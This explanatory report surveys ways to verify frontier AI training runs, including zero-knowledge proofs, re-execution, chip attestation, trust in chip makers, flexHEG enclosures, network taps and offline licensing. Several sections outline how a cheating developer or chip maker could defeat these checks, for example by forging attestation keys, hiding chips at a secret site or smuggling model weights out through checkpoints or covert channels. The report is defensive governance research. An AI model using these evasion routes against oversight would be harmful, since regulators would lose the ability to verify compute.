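A zero-knowledge proof would make the neutral data centre unnecessary. It is a short file the Prover creates to show that a calculation followed certain rules, without revealing the private inputs. The Prover rewrites the training step as a large set of equations and proves that it knows values that satisfy all of them. Checking is quick because the Verifier can combine many equations at random. In one common technique, the Verifier can check a sum of a billion terms in 30 short rounds of questions, and a false answer almost certainly leads to a contradiction.

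The guarantee rests on mathematics, so the Verifier doesn't have to trust any chip. But creating the proof is very slow. The largest language models for which anyone has proved a training step have 13 billion parameters, according to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), which reviews the field as of November 2026. The step was LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the model and trains a small add-on. The system used, *VeriLoRA* (2025), took 122 to 249 seconds to prove each step for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself.

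*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 to 31 seconds per step for the same kind of training, but Xia and colleagues found no mention of the model's size in it. Its method combines the proofs for a whole run into one file of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in under a fifth of a second.

Proofs for training that updates every weight have covered much smaller models. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), a system called zkDL proves each update of a network with 10 million parameters in under a second.

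Much of the slowdown comes from having to account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues note that proving one LoRA step for a 7-billion-parameter model takes a total of 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory, which the prover must work through one layer at a time. Proofs also use exact arithmetic on whole numbers, which AI chips aren't built for.

At a 1,000-fold slowdown, the example cluster would take about 246 years to prove the whole example run. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that the overhead for training is about 500,000-fold. At that rate, the proof would take more than 120,000 years.

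*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids the computation needed to prove training by proving only the finished model's performance. The developer commits to the model, an auditor then chooses test text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. Proving the main operations took 131 seconds for a 13-billion-parameter model and 512 tokens. Such a proof could certify the result of a safety test, but it provides no evidence of how the model was trained.

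Sampling is a more promising way to reduce the compute needed. If the example run has a million steps, each takes 21.6 GPU-hours. Proving 300 random steps at a slowdown of 1,000 would take about 6.5 million GPU-hours, or 30% of the run, which is still too much but far less than proving every step would take.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose also sampling within each step. During training, the GPUs would hash intermediate results and network taps would hash the traffic between servers. The auditor would later choose a step, a layer and 4,605 random entries in a table of results. The Prover would re-run that step on its own GPUs and prove only that the chosen entries are correct. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing them all is about $10^{-20}$. The proof would also follow the rounding rules of the GPU's own arithmetic, whereas earlier systems prove a simplified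 version of the model.

They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, mostly to make the run repeatable. Nobody has built it, and they estimate that a deployable proof of concept is about 36 months away. The design covers only dense models in one data centre, and leaves out mixtures of experts and reinforcement learning. They say the riskiest part is the proof of the backward pass, which calculates the gradients, and that nobody has demonstrated one for a million parameters or more. zkDL and VeriLoRA have both demonstrated such proofs in simplified arithmetic, so the claim can be true only of proofs of the exact arithmetic that the design needs. The sampling would also probably miss a single false step among a million, as it would with re-execution.

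Cankaya's overview made isolated clusters the first choice and zero-knowledge proofs the fallback. In a later update, Cankaya reported underestimating how soon such proofs would be viable, and expects them to remove much of the need for an isolated site.

### Combining re-execution with attestation

Re-execution can show that a transcript is possible, but not that the Prover's chips were working on it at the time. Attested software can provide evidence of this by recording values during the run. In Shavit's plan, each chip's firmware occasionally stops at a random moment, hashes the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory and stores the hash. The Prover later has to produce a transcript that leads to those weights.

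At Shavit's suggested rate of one snapshot per chip every ten days, the example cluster would record about 90,000 snapshots. If 100 of its chips spent the 90 days training a secret model, about 900 of those snapshots would fit no declared transcript. The snapshots would also expose the glued run, since those from the banned model's first 60 days would match none of the declared checkpoints. As long as the Prover hasn't tampered with the firmware, the snapshots are much stronger evidence than a 3% chance of re-running the right segment. Shavit assumes that a determined Prover could tamper with it, and proposes that inspectors examine a random sample of chips for signs of tampering.

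Re-execution doesn't depend on the Prover's chips. A Prover with a stolen signing key could certify a false list of training data, but training on that list wouldn't produce the declared checkpoints, and a few re-runs on the neutral cluster would reveal the mismatch. To pass both checks, the Prover would have to forge the signatures and build a transcript that produces the declared checkpoints when re-run. If the defences against false transcripts hold, the only way to build such a transcript is to carry out the declared training. Neither check would find a model that the Prover trained on chips the Verifier doesn't know about.

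## How far must chip makers be trusted?

A re-run on a neutral cluster can expose a false transcript even if every chip in the Prover's cluster gives false reports. But the list of chips, their firmware versions and the evidence that approved software stayed in place all depend on signatures that trace back to a chip maker. A Prover with the maker's help could falsify these records without opening any servers.

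### What the maker controls

| What the maker controls | What it could make a Verifier believe |
|---|---|
| The chip's design | That approved firmware is running, when a hidden circuit is supplying a false measurement; or that the chip is slower than it is |
| The secret key in each chip | That a report came from a certain chip, when someone with a copy of its key wrote it |
| The certificate authority | That a key made on a laptop belongs to a genuine chip |
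| Signed firmware | That the chip measured its software, when altered firmware made up the result |
| The attestation service | That a report passed its checks, when it failed them |
| Revocation | That a stolen key is still good, or that an honest Prover's key is stolen |

The certificate authority is probably the easiest of these to abuse. As Gloria Z explains, anyone who holds a chip's key, or can certify a new one, can in principle produce valid reports of any measurement without having the chip. Suppose the Prover has moved 2,000 of the example cluster's 10,000 chips to a secret site. The maker could certify 2,000 new keys under the missing chips' identities, and an ordinary server could use them to sign the daily certificates. A Verifier working remotely wouldn't notice that the chips were gone, though inspectors who counted them would.

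A maker that kept copies of the original keys could forge attestations without issuing new certificates. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists as an assumption behind today's TEEs that the manufacturer doesn't know the root of trust or the attestation keys. An outsider can't easily confirm this, because a chip typically gets its secret in the factory. In CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide*, which covers an open design discussed below, the factory burns the secret into tiny fuses while the chip's debugging access is open. Copying the secret at that point would leave no trace in the finished chip.

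A dishonest chip designer could affect the compute count as well as the measurements, since, as Baker and colleagues point out, it might publish false performance figures. The ceiling on the example run, $7.8\times10^{25}$ FLOP, is based on a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second per chip. If the chips were really 30% faster, the ceiling would be $1.01\times10^{26}$, just over California's threshold. The Verifier could get an approximate figure by testing new chips against known ones, or an exact one by examining the circuits.

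Firmware is a subtler problem because it helps measure itself, so a malicious version with a valid signature might report the hash of the clean version. The chip maker could sign the malicious version for a single customer, and nobody else would receive a copy to inspect.

The attestation service is the easiest to do without. A Verifier can download the maker's certificates and check the reports on its own computers. The Verifier would still need to know which firmware hashes to expect. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could work these out together by simulating a correct startup.

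A maker that controls revocation could protect a cheating Prover by keeping quiet about a stolen key. It could also revoke the keys of an honest Prover in a rival country. That Prover could keep training on its chips but could no longer use them to prove claims about its training runs.

How the maker was compromised affects which of these a Verifier should worry about most. A hacker would probably go after the certificate authority's signing key, because one successful theft works for every chip under that authority until somebody notices. Adding a backdoor to a design takes much longer and involves more people. A government could order a company to sign one firmware file or a few certificates and forbid it to tell anyone. Only a handful of employees would need to know, so there would be few potential whistleblowers.

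### How many makers one report depends on

A Blackwell server's report depends on at least two chip makers. NVIDIA certifies the GPUs. Intel or AMD certifies the CPU, and only the CPU's report can cover the training program. If the certificate also covers network cards from another company, it depends on a third maker. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures chips for both NVIDIA and AMD, so a server with AMD processors, NVIDIA GPUs and another company's network cards depends on at least four companies. In a Vera Rubin rack, NVIDIA designs the CPU, the GPU and the links between them.

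Having more makers doesn't make a report safer if each one vouches for a different part of it. Suppose three certifying makers each have a 5% chance of being compromised, independently of one another. The chance that at least one part of the report is unreliable is

$$1 - 0.95^3 \approx 14\%$$

If NVIDIA, Intel and AMD all had to vouch for the *same* fact, a false report would require all three to be compromised, and the chance would fall to $0.05^3$, or one in 8,000. In current reports, one compromised company is enough, so the 14% figure applies. The calculation also assumes that the companies would be compromised independently, which is doubtful because one government could give orders to all three.

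### Home regulators and rival states

A US regulator can accept having to trust NVIDIA, because it can prosecute the company for fraud and because NVIDIA would be risking its whole business to help one customer cheat. The regulator's main worry is incompetence, meaning that someone steals a key or finds a flaw the company missed. A European regulator has less legal power over an American chip maker, but the maker has roughly the same commercial incentives to be honest.

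China would be in a different position if it were a treaty partner checking an American developer's run, because the developer and the chip makers would answer to the same government, which might want the report to be false. Gloria Z thinks it is "likely unacceptable" to rely only on vendors headquartered in one country. Baker and colleagues say most of the research problems they list receive little or no work, because it is unusual to assume that designers, manufacturers, cloud companies and users are all colluding.

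The maker's nationality also matters to the Prover. If a Chinese developer trained on NVIDIA chips, an American Verifier could put a fair amount of trust in the attestation. But the developer would have to trust an American company not to leak the model's weights or switch off the chips.

### The H20 dispute

This fear became public on 31 July 2025, when China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a chip NVIDIA designed for the Chinese market (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang hauled before China’s cyber cops*). The regulator wanted the company to explain "backdoor security risks" and hand over supporting documents, according to Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*.

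The regulator offered little evidence. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it cited US lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips and said unnamed American experts had revealed that NVIDIA's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. It didn't identify a circuit or a piece of code. NVIDIA denied the accusation. According to heise online's *Nvidia's response to China*, NVIDIA's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that "there is no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and argued that kill switches create single points of failure.

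The regulator doesn't appear to have published a finding since. *China Reconsiders U.S. AI Processors*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that China required a security review of NVIDIA's processors and urged its AI companies to buy domestic ones in the meantime. MLex's *China tightens tech supply chains with Nvidia H200 curbs, software ban* (2026) reports that Chinese companies received a customs notice in January 2026 to stop importing the more powerful H200. The notice isn't good evidence that the review found anything. BGR's *China Is Cracking Down On Nvidia Graphics Cards (For Good Reasons)* describes experts as split over whether the crackdown reflects security concerns, support for domestic chip makers or bargaining tactics.

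The tracking proposals that the regulator complained about have moved closer to becoming law. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Department would have to require a "chip security mechanism" that reveals illegal diversion of the exported chips the act covers. The mechanism could be a location signal or an on-site audit.

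An industry association that includes NVIDIA called the act's requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA staff privately told him the company could meet the requirements, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026). In November the act was one of three chip-security bills that Congress might attach to the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed had agreed to attach three chip-export bills. NVIDIA has said it will require certain overseas cloud companies to verify where its chips are, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026).

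A law requiring location checks would oblige an American chip maker to help its government monitor chips abroad. A check that everyone knows about isn't a backdoor, but a foreign buyer could reasonably wonder what else the government might require. NVIDIA can't settle the matter with a denial, because a dishonest company would issue the same one, so outsiders would have to examine the chip.

### The same problem with Huawei

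Baker and colleagues name Huawei among the AI chip designers that have built or announced plans for some version of confidential computing. A Chinese developer could then give American inspectors a certificate that leads back to Huawei, and they would have the same reasons to doubt Huawei that Chinese inspectors have to doubt NVIDIA. False performance figures might be a bigger risk with Huawei than with NVIDIA, because American engineers have less experience with Huawei's chips.

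If a treaty let each side attest with its own chips, each would therefore receive evidence that the other government could have faked. Chinese developers could use NVIDIA chips to convince Washington, but after the H20 dispute it is hard to imagine Beijing allowing this for China's most valuable models. American developers are no more likely to train on Huawei chips to convince Beijing.

### Open roots of trust

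One response is to publish the design of the part that does the measuring and signing. Two projects have made real progress.

OpenTitan is a complete security chip with a public design. According to Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026), the first version, made by the Taiwanese company Nuvoton, has been shipping in Chromebooks since March 2026, and Google expected to install it in its data centres later that year. Engineers run more than 40,000 tests on the design every night. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust* describes work by the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, Google and lowRISC, the nonprofit that maintains the project, to find weaknesses in the physical chip.

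Caliptra is more relevant to AI clusters because makers can build it into a larger chip, such as a CPU or GPU. Microsoft, AMD, Google and NVIDIA founded it in 2022. *Caliptra 2.1* (Bryankel, 2025) describes published code and test results, with formal verification by outside firms. The specification from CHIPS Alliance, the open-hardware group that hosts the project, lists commitments to use Caliptra in Google's and Microsoft's own cloud chips and in AMD's server chips. No company appears to have named a commercially available AI accelerator that contains it.

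Caliptra is small enough that experts could realistically review all of it. It has about 1.64 million logic gates, or about 6.6 million transistors at four per gate, which is less than a hundredth of 1% of the 80 billion in an H100. But the other 99.99% of the chip would stay secret, and Baker and colleagues warn that a maker could include an open root of trust as a decoy that isn't properly connected to the rest. Even a root of trust that works correctly can give misleading measurements if the circuits around it pass it the wrong firmware to hash.

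A rival state also has reason to object to Caliptra's governance. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra* (2025), the four founding companies, all American, decide major technical issues by a three-quarters vote. But anyone may inspect the design or use it without charge, so Huawei could in principle build the same block into its own chips.

### Sharing control of keys and firmware

The certificate authority would be less powerful if a report needed signatures from more than one party. Work on this is under way for commercial reasons, because data-centre operators and their tenants want to put their own identity certificates on hardware they didn't make. CHIPS Alliance (2026) describes a specification from Google and AMD engineers that would allow it:

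1. The chip generates a new pair of keys and keeps the private one.
2. It produces a signed request that ties the new public key to the chip's existing identity and measurements.
3. The operator or tenant checks the request and issues its own certificate for the new key.

In verification, the operator and the tenant may both be the Prover, so the Verifier would have to issue the extra certificate. If the agreement accepted only reports with both the maker's certificate and the Verifier's, the maker could no longer pass off nonexistent chips as real on its own.

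The weak point is step 2, which relies on the identity the maker issued. A maker that cheated during this step could get the Verifier to certify a key held in ordinary software. Inspectors could reduce this risk by connecting directly to each chip in person, but they still couldn't tell whether a hidden circuit would later leak the new key.

The Verifier could also take over approval of firmware. Baker and colleagues propose revoking the maker's authority to sign updates, which would prevent it from secretly replacing the version inspectors had approved. The maker knows the chip best and would presumably still write security fixes, so the Verifier would have to review every update before signing it. A public log of approved versions would help, as it does for training code, but malicious firmware that was in the chip from the start could still report the hash of a logged version.

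### Keys that nobody writes

A physically unclonable function (PUF) removes the need to put a key into the chip. It turns tiny, random manufacturing differences between circuits into a number unique to each chip. The chip derives its key from this number each time it starts, so the maker has no list of keys to lose or hand over.

PUFs don't seem to remove the need to trust whoever supplies the keys, although Gloria Z presents them as the one way to do so. Someone has to read the public key from each new chip and certify that it belongs to a genuine chip, so the certificate authority is still needed. The maker also designs the PUF and could add a way to read its output. PUFs would be most useful together with a second certificate from the Verifier.

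### Several makers checking each other

Baker and colleagues suggest that when several of the Verifier's machines repeat the same calculation, they should come from different suppliers. A backdoor could then change the result unnoticed only if the suppliers had coordinated. This should work well on the Verifier's own equipment. Chips from an American and a Chinese maker would be a particularly good pair, since their governments are unlikely to collude.

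Checking one chip maker's claims against another's is much harder on the Prover's cluster. The CPU's maker vouches for the program and the GPU's maker for the GPU's firmware, so neither can contradict the other. Each server would need a second security chip, from another maker, to measure the same startup independently, and the AI chips would have to be redesigned to allow this. Some proposed devices outside the chips avoid the need for a chip that both sides trust.

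### Cutting chips open

Inspectors can check the hardware directly by destroying some of it. Technicians remove a chip's layers one at a time and photograph each with an electron microscope, as the industry already does to analyse failures and settle patent disputes. The inspectors must then check that the photographs match the layout the maker disclosed, that this layout implements the disclosed circuit with nothing added, and that the circuit itself contains no backdoor. Baker and colleagues list matching a scanned layout to the maker's design files as an open research problem.

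A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, so stripping and photographing them one at a time could be very slow. Baker and colleagues suggest using many copies of the chip, stripping each to a different depth and photographing all the layers at once. This would work for a backdoor in the design, which every copy contains. It could easily miss a change to only a few chips, because an altered chip might be photographed at a different layer from the one that was changed.

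Finding individually altered chips requires complete scans of a random sample. If 100 of the example's 10,000 chips were altered, scanning 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Scanning destroys the chips, so at \$30,000 each, the loss would be \$9 million. If only ten were altered, inspectors would have to scan about 2,600 chips, worth \$78 million, for the same chance. Photographing only the security block of each chip would be faster but would still destroy the chip.

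Scanning can also check the firmware in read-only memory, which matters because that firmware runs first and could report false information about itself. Scanning can't reveal whether the maker kept a copy of a chip's key. The maker would also have to disclose its designs to foreign inspectors. Baker and colleagues think this may be a smaller loss than it seems, since thieves have reportedly already taken much of the leading chips' intellectual property.

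### The unsolved problems and the bill

Baker and colleagues list six obstacles to trusting the security features of AI chips:

| Problem | Their evidence or reasoning |
|---|---|
| Mixed track records | In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification |
| Weak security practices | Makers rarely ask leading outside laboratories to attack their chips |
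| Performance competes with security | Stronger protection can slow a chip down or delay its release |
| Untrusted supply chains | The Verifier may distrust both the designer and the factory |
| Untrusted surroundings | The Prover may control the building and the network |
| Little room for repair | Nobody can usually fix a hardware flaw after manufacture |

They regard the last four as inherent in the approach. The first two could improve, and in some products they have. Hackers often broke the startup protection on iPhones in the early 2010s, but publicly known methods now work only on phones running software that is several years old. AI chips still needed improvement when Baker and colleagues wrote in 2025. NVIDIA offered no rewards to outsiders who found flaws. Its GPUs also handled security on a processor that did other work, whereas the experts they interviewed often recommended a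 separate region used only for security.

If the flaws in existing chips can't be fixed, the remaining option is to replace the chips. Baker and colleagues put the cost at \$120 billion, based on 4 million H100s (roughly the number of data-centre GPUs NVIDIA shipped in 2023) at \$30,000 each. For the example cluster, the cost would be \$300 million. The worldwide cost would be higher now, because NVIDIA has sold many more chips since.

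Most of this figure is money that developers will spend anyway as they upgrade, though its size makes immediate replacement look unrealistic. If makers built a well-tested security block into the next generation of chips, the extra cost would be a small part of the total. This approach would take several years, during which older chips could still train models without producing trustworthy reports.

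### Certificates that have to last

A regulator or treaty partner may still need a 2026 certificate in 2036, perhaps to investigate a model that turned out to be dangerous. By then somebody may be able to forge the signatures on it, in which case nobody could tell the original from a forgery.

AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs sign their reports with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve method. A sufficiently large quantum computer could forge ECDSA signatures. There may be other reasons to replace ECDSA soon. The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) reports that in December 2026 US officials urged a faster move to new cryptography because of discoveries about methods now in use, although they saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The discoveries are unpublished, so it isn't publicly known whether they affect ECDSA.

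The open designs are further along in replacing it. The first OpenTitan chip can check its startup software with SLH-DSA, a method that relies only on hash functions and that quantum computers aren't expected to break. Google plans for the second version to support ML-DSA, which relies on the mathematics of lattices, for both startup and attestation. Caliptra 2.1 already includes ML-DSA.

Whether a chip already in a data centre can switch to a new signature method depends on which part of it uses the old one. A firmware update might be able to change how the chip signs reports, but it can't change the code in read-only memory that checks the first piece of firmware at every startup. If that code accepts only an old kind of signature, anyone who can forge that kind can load their own firmware, and the new signatures on the reports would be worthless.

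The Verifier can protect old certificates without waiting for new chips. Because the daily certificates form a chain, the 32-byte hash of the last one fixes the contents of all 90. If the two sides publish that hash when the run ends, someone who learns to forge signatures in 2036 can't produce an alternative set that matches it, because the protection depends on the hash function rather than the signature method. The published hash also helps if someone steals the maker's key after the run and the maker has to revoke it. Publishing a hash every day would be better, because if someone stole the key during the run, the certificates issued before the theft would also be protected.

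## Would purpose-built verification hardware work better?

Caliptra and similar projects try to make part of an AI chip trustworthy. Another option is to leave the chip as it is and do the checking in a separate device that is built for verification and simple enough to examine closely. Researchers have proposed two main designs: a small processor sealed in a box with each accelerator, and network taps that record traffic for later spot checks. A different proposal, offline licensing, would make chips stop working unless an authority keeps renewing their permission to run.

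### A second processor in a sealed box

Petrie and colleagues' design, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEG), puts each accelerator or small group of accelerators in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra chip, the guarantee processor. The design of this chip is public. In the strongest version, all data and instructions reach the accelerator through a component that the guarantee processor can read. The Verifier can then treat the accelerator as a black box and rely on the record of what went in and out.

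A run would go roughly like this:

1. The developer declares which devices will exchange data.
2. The guarantee processors look up each other's public keys and set up encrypted links between those devices only. The rules can also require an outside body to approve the list.
3. The developer's software declares each operation, such as a matrix multiplication. The guarantee processor recomputes a random part of the result to check it.
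4. The guarantee processors combine their records into a signed claim, such as "this model took less than $10^{25}$ FLOP", which doesn't reveal the exact number.
5. If someone opens an enclosure, its sensors trigger a circuit that erases the keys, so the device can't sign any more claims.

The guarantee processor can be much slower than the accelerator. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it fast enough to recheck the work of one of the 192 processing units on a Blackwell chip, or about half a percent of the total.

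Encryption is more demanding. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it takes about 75 operations per byte, so encrypting all of an H100's NVLink traffic would take

$$\frac{900\times10^{9}\ \text{bytes/s} \times 75}{1.98\times10^{15}\ \text{operations/s}} \approx 3\%$$

of the chip's computing power, or a similar share of its energy and board space. Encrypting the traffic to the chip's memory would take another 11%. Blackwell chips already encrypt NVLink, but a flexHEG device would need control over the keys.

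The enclosure may be the hardest part to build. A single Nvidia B200 GPU gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while keeping probes out. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, only four products had the top rating under FIPS 140, a US standard for security hardware, and all four were small cryptographic devices. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat even the best enclosures available.

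Repairs make this worse. Meta's training run for Llama 3 had 466 interruptions in 54 days on 16,000 GPUs, and hardware faults caused most of the unexpected ones. At the same rate per GPU, the example cluster would have about five interruptions a day. If nobody may open a sealed box, each box needs spare chips inside.

Building the guarantee processor into the accelerator would give the best security, but Petrie and Aarne's estimates imply a wait of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Chip makers would need one to four years to add it to the leading designs, and older chips would then take 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use.

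A faster route is to replace the network card, which connects a server to the rest of the cluster. Amazon already puts its own network cards in 72-GPU NVIDIA racks. But the GPUs in such a rack communicate over NVLink, which bypasses the network card. Each Blackwell GPU has a peak of about $2.5\times10^{15}$ operations per second at 16-bit precision, so in 90 days one rack could do up to $1.4\times10^{24}$ FLOP without sending traffic between its GPUs through the card. That is above the treaty draft's limit. The card could also read the GPUs' memory directly, although Petrie and Aarne warn that a skilled attacker might falsify those readings.

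David Dalrymple's original, more ambitious idea for FlexHEG was that chips would enforce an agreed set of rules without reporting anything to anyone. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first, because a chip can't detect malicious intent and nobody could justify relying completely on hardware that had never been widely used. So their version still needs occasional inspections and a register of chips.

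### Taps, random samples and a sealed room

Harack and colleagues propose installing narrow-purpose verification hardware in the Prover's data centres and running the tests in a neutral data centre. Cankaya has worked out a version in which the sensitive data never leaves the Prover's site and there is no digital chip that both sides have to trust.

Cankaya avoids shared chips because it is so difficult to prove that a chip has no backdoor. Researchers have hidden a backdoor by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and such a backdoor is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that nuclear rivals could both trust, and have not got beyond extremely simple chips.

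Cankaya's plan differs from flexHEG mainly in what each side has to trust. FlexHEG needs both sides to trust the guarantee processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three, from different manufacturers, and letting the majority decide. In Cankaya's plan, each side relies only on digital equipment it made itself. The shared parts are simple optical components such as splitters, which are glass fibres fused together so that they copy a light signal. Both sides can inspect a splitter under a microscope.

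The process has two stages. The first happens continuously:

1. A splitter copies the traffic entering and leaving a group of servers to the Verifier's tap, which hashes the data without interpreting it.
2. The tap sends the hashes out over a fibre that the Prover can also read. The Prover hashes its own copy of the traffic to confirm that the tap isn't sending anything else.
3. The Prover's equipment converts the signal from light to electricity and back, then sends it on at a different time. This removes any message hidden in the light or the timing. Another splitter lets the Verifier confirm that the hashes haven't changed.
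4. The Prover stores the traffic, along with a list of what each stretch of it contains.

Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random:

1. The request enters a sealed room in the Prover's building through a one-way optical link.
2. The Prover supplies the data behind those hashes.
3. At least three separate computer systems check the data and re-run the declared computation. The Prover trusts one system, the Verifier another and a third party the last.
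4. A result leaves the room only if the systems agree.

In each system, a small trusted device gives ordinary AI chips the inputs but not the answer that the Prover declared, then compares their results with that answer. A compromised chip would have to do the calculation properly to produce a match, because it wouldn't have the declared answer to copy.

The Verifier's system could still leak one bit at a time by disagreeing on purpose. Cankaya would set a limit on disagreements and investigate if they exceeded it.

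The Prover could also try to get data past the taps, for example by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya thinks it is realistic to keep such hidden channels below a few kilobits per second, but not to eliminate them. That limit may be enough, because sending out a 1-terabyte model at one kilobit per second would take about 250 years. The sealed room needs much stricter protection, because even a few leaked bits about the Prover's secrets could matter.

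The plan suits inference better than training. For inference, each monitored group can be as small as a few hundred chips, and the traffic at its boundary is mostly questions, answers and files. Training uses the whole cluster, so the taps have to go around all 10,000 chips or on the links between them.

Recording the traffic that crosses a boundary around the whole cluster looks manageable. In the example run, 40 terabytes of text would enter, and a 6-terabyte checkpoint would leave every hour if the storage were outside the boundary. The checkpoints would average about 1.7 gigabytes per second, plus any other traffic across the boundary, while one modern network card can handle 100 gigabytes per second. Recording everything inside the cluster would be much harder, because NVLink can carry 900 gigabytes per second for each H100.

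Taps at the boundary would give the Verifier checkpoint hashes that don't depend on the Prover's software. The taps wouldn't record how the chips got from one checkpoint to the next, so the Verifier would still have to re-run sample segments. If the re-runs were exact, they could also expose a Prover who smuggled out a secret model in the last bits of 16 checkpoints. Re-running 300 of the 2,160 hourly segments would have about a 91% chance of including at least one that ends in an altered checkpoint.

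### Chips that need permission to run

Offline licensing is a way to enforce rules. Ansari describes a version from RAND, and Petrie and Aarne discuss a similar scheme for flexHEG. The basic procedure is:

1. The manufacturer builds the licensing authority's public key into the chip.
2. The chip starts with an allowance of time or computation and counts down as it works.
3. Before the allowance runs out, the owner obtains a new licence signed by the authority. Somebody can carry it into the building on a disk, so the chip doesn't need an internet connection.
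4. The chip checks the signature and renews its allowance.
5. Without a valid licence, the chip stops or slows down. In RAND's version, it falls to 1% of its normal speed.

Petrie and colleagues explain that only an expiring licence can reliably switch a chip off remotely, because the chip's owner could block a stop signal. At 1% of peak speed, the example cluster would take about 116 days to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP and more than three years to reach $10^{25}$.

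A licence helps a Verifier because the authority can refuse to renew it until the Prover hands over its certificates, but it provides no information about what a chip is computing. With 30-day licences, a Prover who stopped sending certificates on day 31 would lose the use of its chips on day 60. Smuggled chips would also stop working once their licences expired. If a licence limits computation instead of time, the owner can leave the chip idle and save the allowance for a secret run.

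The circuitry could be small. Ansari describes a design that spreads thousands of security blocks across the chip, so that an attacker can't disable the check by tampering with one place. Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up 0.5% of the transistors in an H100. Ansari thinks this estimate is too low once the blocks include protection against physical attacks.

Offline licensing carries the greatest risk of abuse, because anyone who can withhold licences can shut down a rival's AI industry. Requiring more signatures doesn't necessarily help. If three governments must all sign each licence, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing. If only one of the three must sign, a government friendly to a cheater can keep the cheater's chips running. Requiring two signatures prevents both problems, unless two of the governments work together.

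Chips could also guarantee their owners a minimum level of service without a licence. Petrie and Aarne point out that if this guarantee is irrevocable, nobody can force owners to install a fix for a security hole in it.

### How far along are they?

Ansari rates 20 mechanisms on a four-point scale. "Near-term" means a mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research, while "requires R&D" means it is plausible but has no working prototype.

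| Mechanism | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Currently deployable |
| Remote attestation with commercial TEEs | Near-term |
| TEE attestation of training, to a standard suitable for governance | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG claims | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
| Remote disablement | Requires R&D technically; speculative politically |
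| Joint approval of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

The rating for TEE attestation relies partly on Ansari's outdated claim about multi-GPU support, but it probably still holds for a whole cluster. Network taps aren't among the 20 mechanisms. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on data-centre computation aren't verifiable today but would be after five years of serious effort.

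Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG to be ready for large-scale deployment by 2027. That now looks out of reach, since Ansari reported in April 2026 that nobody had manufactured the design or tested it against physical attacks. The existing prototype takes detailed power measurements, which is only a small part of the plan. Petrie and Aarne's estimates for developing the main parts total roughly 40 to 90 person-years, and they expect a major project to cost \$10 million to \$100 million, which is at most a third of the price of the example cluster's chips.

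The network approach can borrow more from existing products. Deutsche Börse, which runs the Frankfurt stock exchange, uses 60 devices to tap, timestamp and record its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University have built NetWarden, a system that removes signals hidden in message headers and timing. NetWarden runs on a programmable switch. A version with the logic fixed in hardware would be harder to hack, but nobody has built one yet.

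Amodo Design, an engineering company, has compared ways to tap AI data centres and is testing optical splitters at 53 to 112 billion symbols per second. The results will help show whether the Verifier can quickly and cheaply tap the links inside a training cluster.

Amodo has also begun experiments with memory wipes, in which a machine must fill its memory with known data and return parts of it. Cankaya describes this work as early-stage and estimates that wiping the main memory of a few hundred chips would take tens of minutes, while wiping their solid-state drives would take hours. A half-hour wipe every day would take up about 2% of the training time.

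The Verifier would also need to confirm that the answers came from the machine under test. A server can read its own memory in 70 to 200 nanoseconds, but fetching data from another server takes 1,000 to 2,000. Timing noise on a well-tuned connection is usually under 80 nanoseconds, so the difference should be measurable. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated this between servers.

The closest precedent for the sealed room is TrustGuard, a small device that rechecks an untrusted processor's work before releasing its output. The prototype has only 3,543 lines of hardware code, short enough to prove mathematically that it works correctly. The room in Cankaya's plan has a harder task because it must also reassemble files and re-run AI models.

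### Comparing the designs

| | Confidential computing | FlexHEG | Taps and a sealed room | Offline licensing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What can the Verifier check? | Software loaded at launch, and whatever that software records | Data going in and out of accelerators, and possibly their memory | Traffic at the boundary, and samples of the work behind it | Which chips still have permission to run |
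| Whom must it trust? | Chip makers and guards | The makers of the guarantee processor and enclosure | The makers of its own equipment, and guards | The chip's maker and the licensing authority |
| Does it work with existing chips? | Yes, from the H100 onwards | Possibly, with a new network card | Yes | Possibly, with new firmware |
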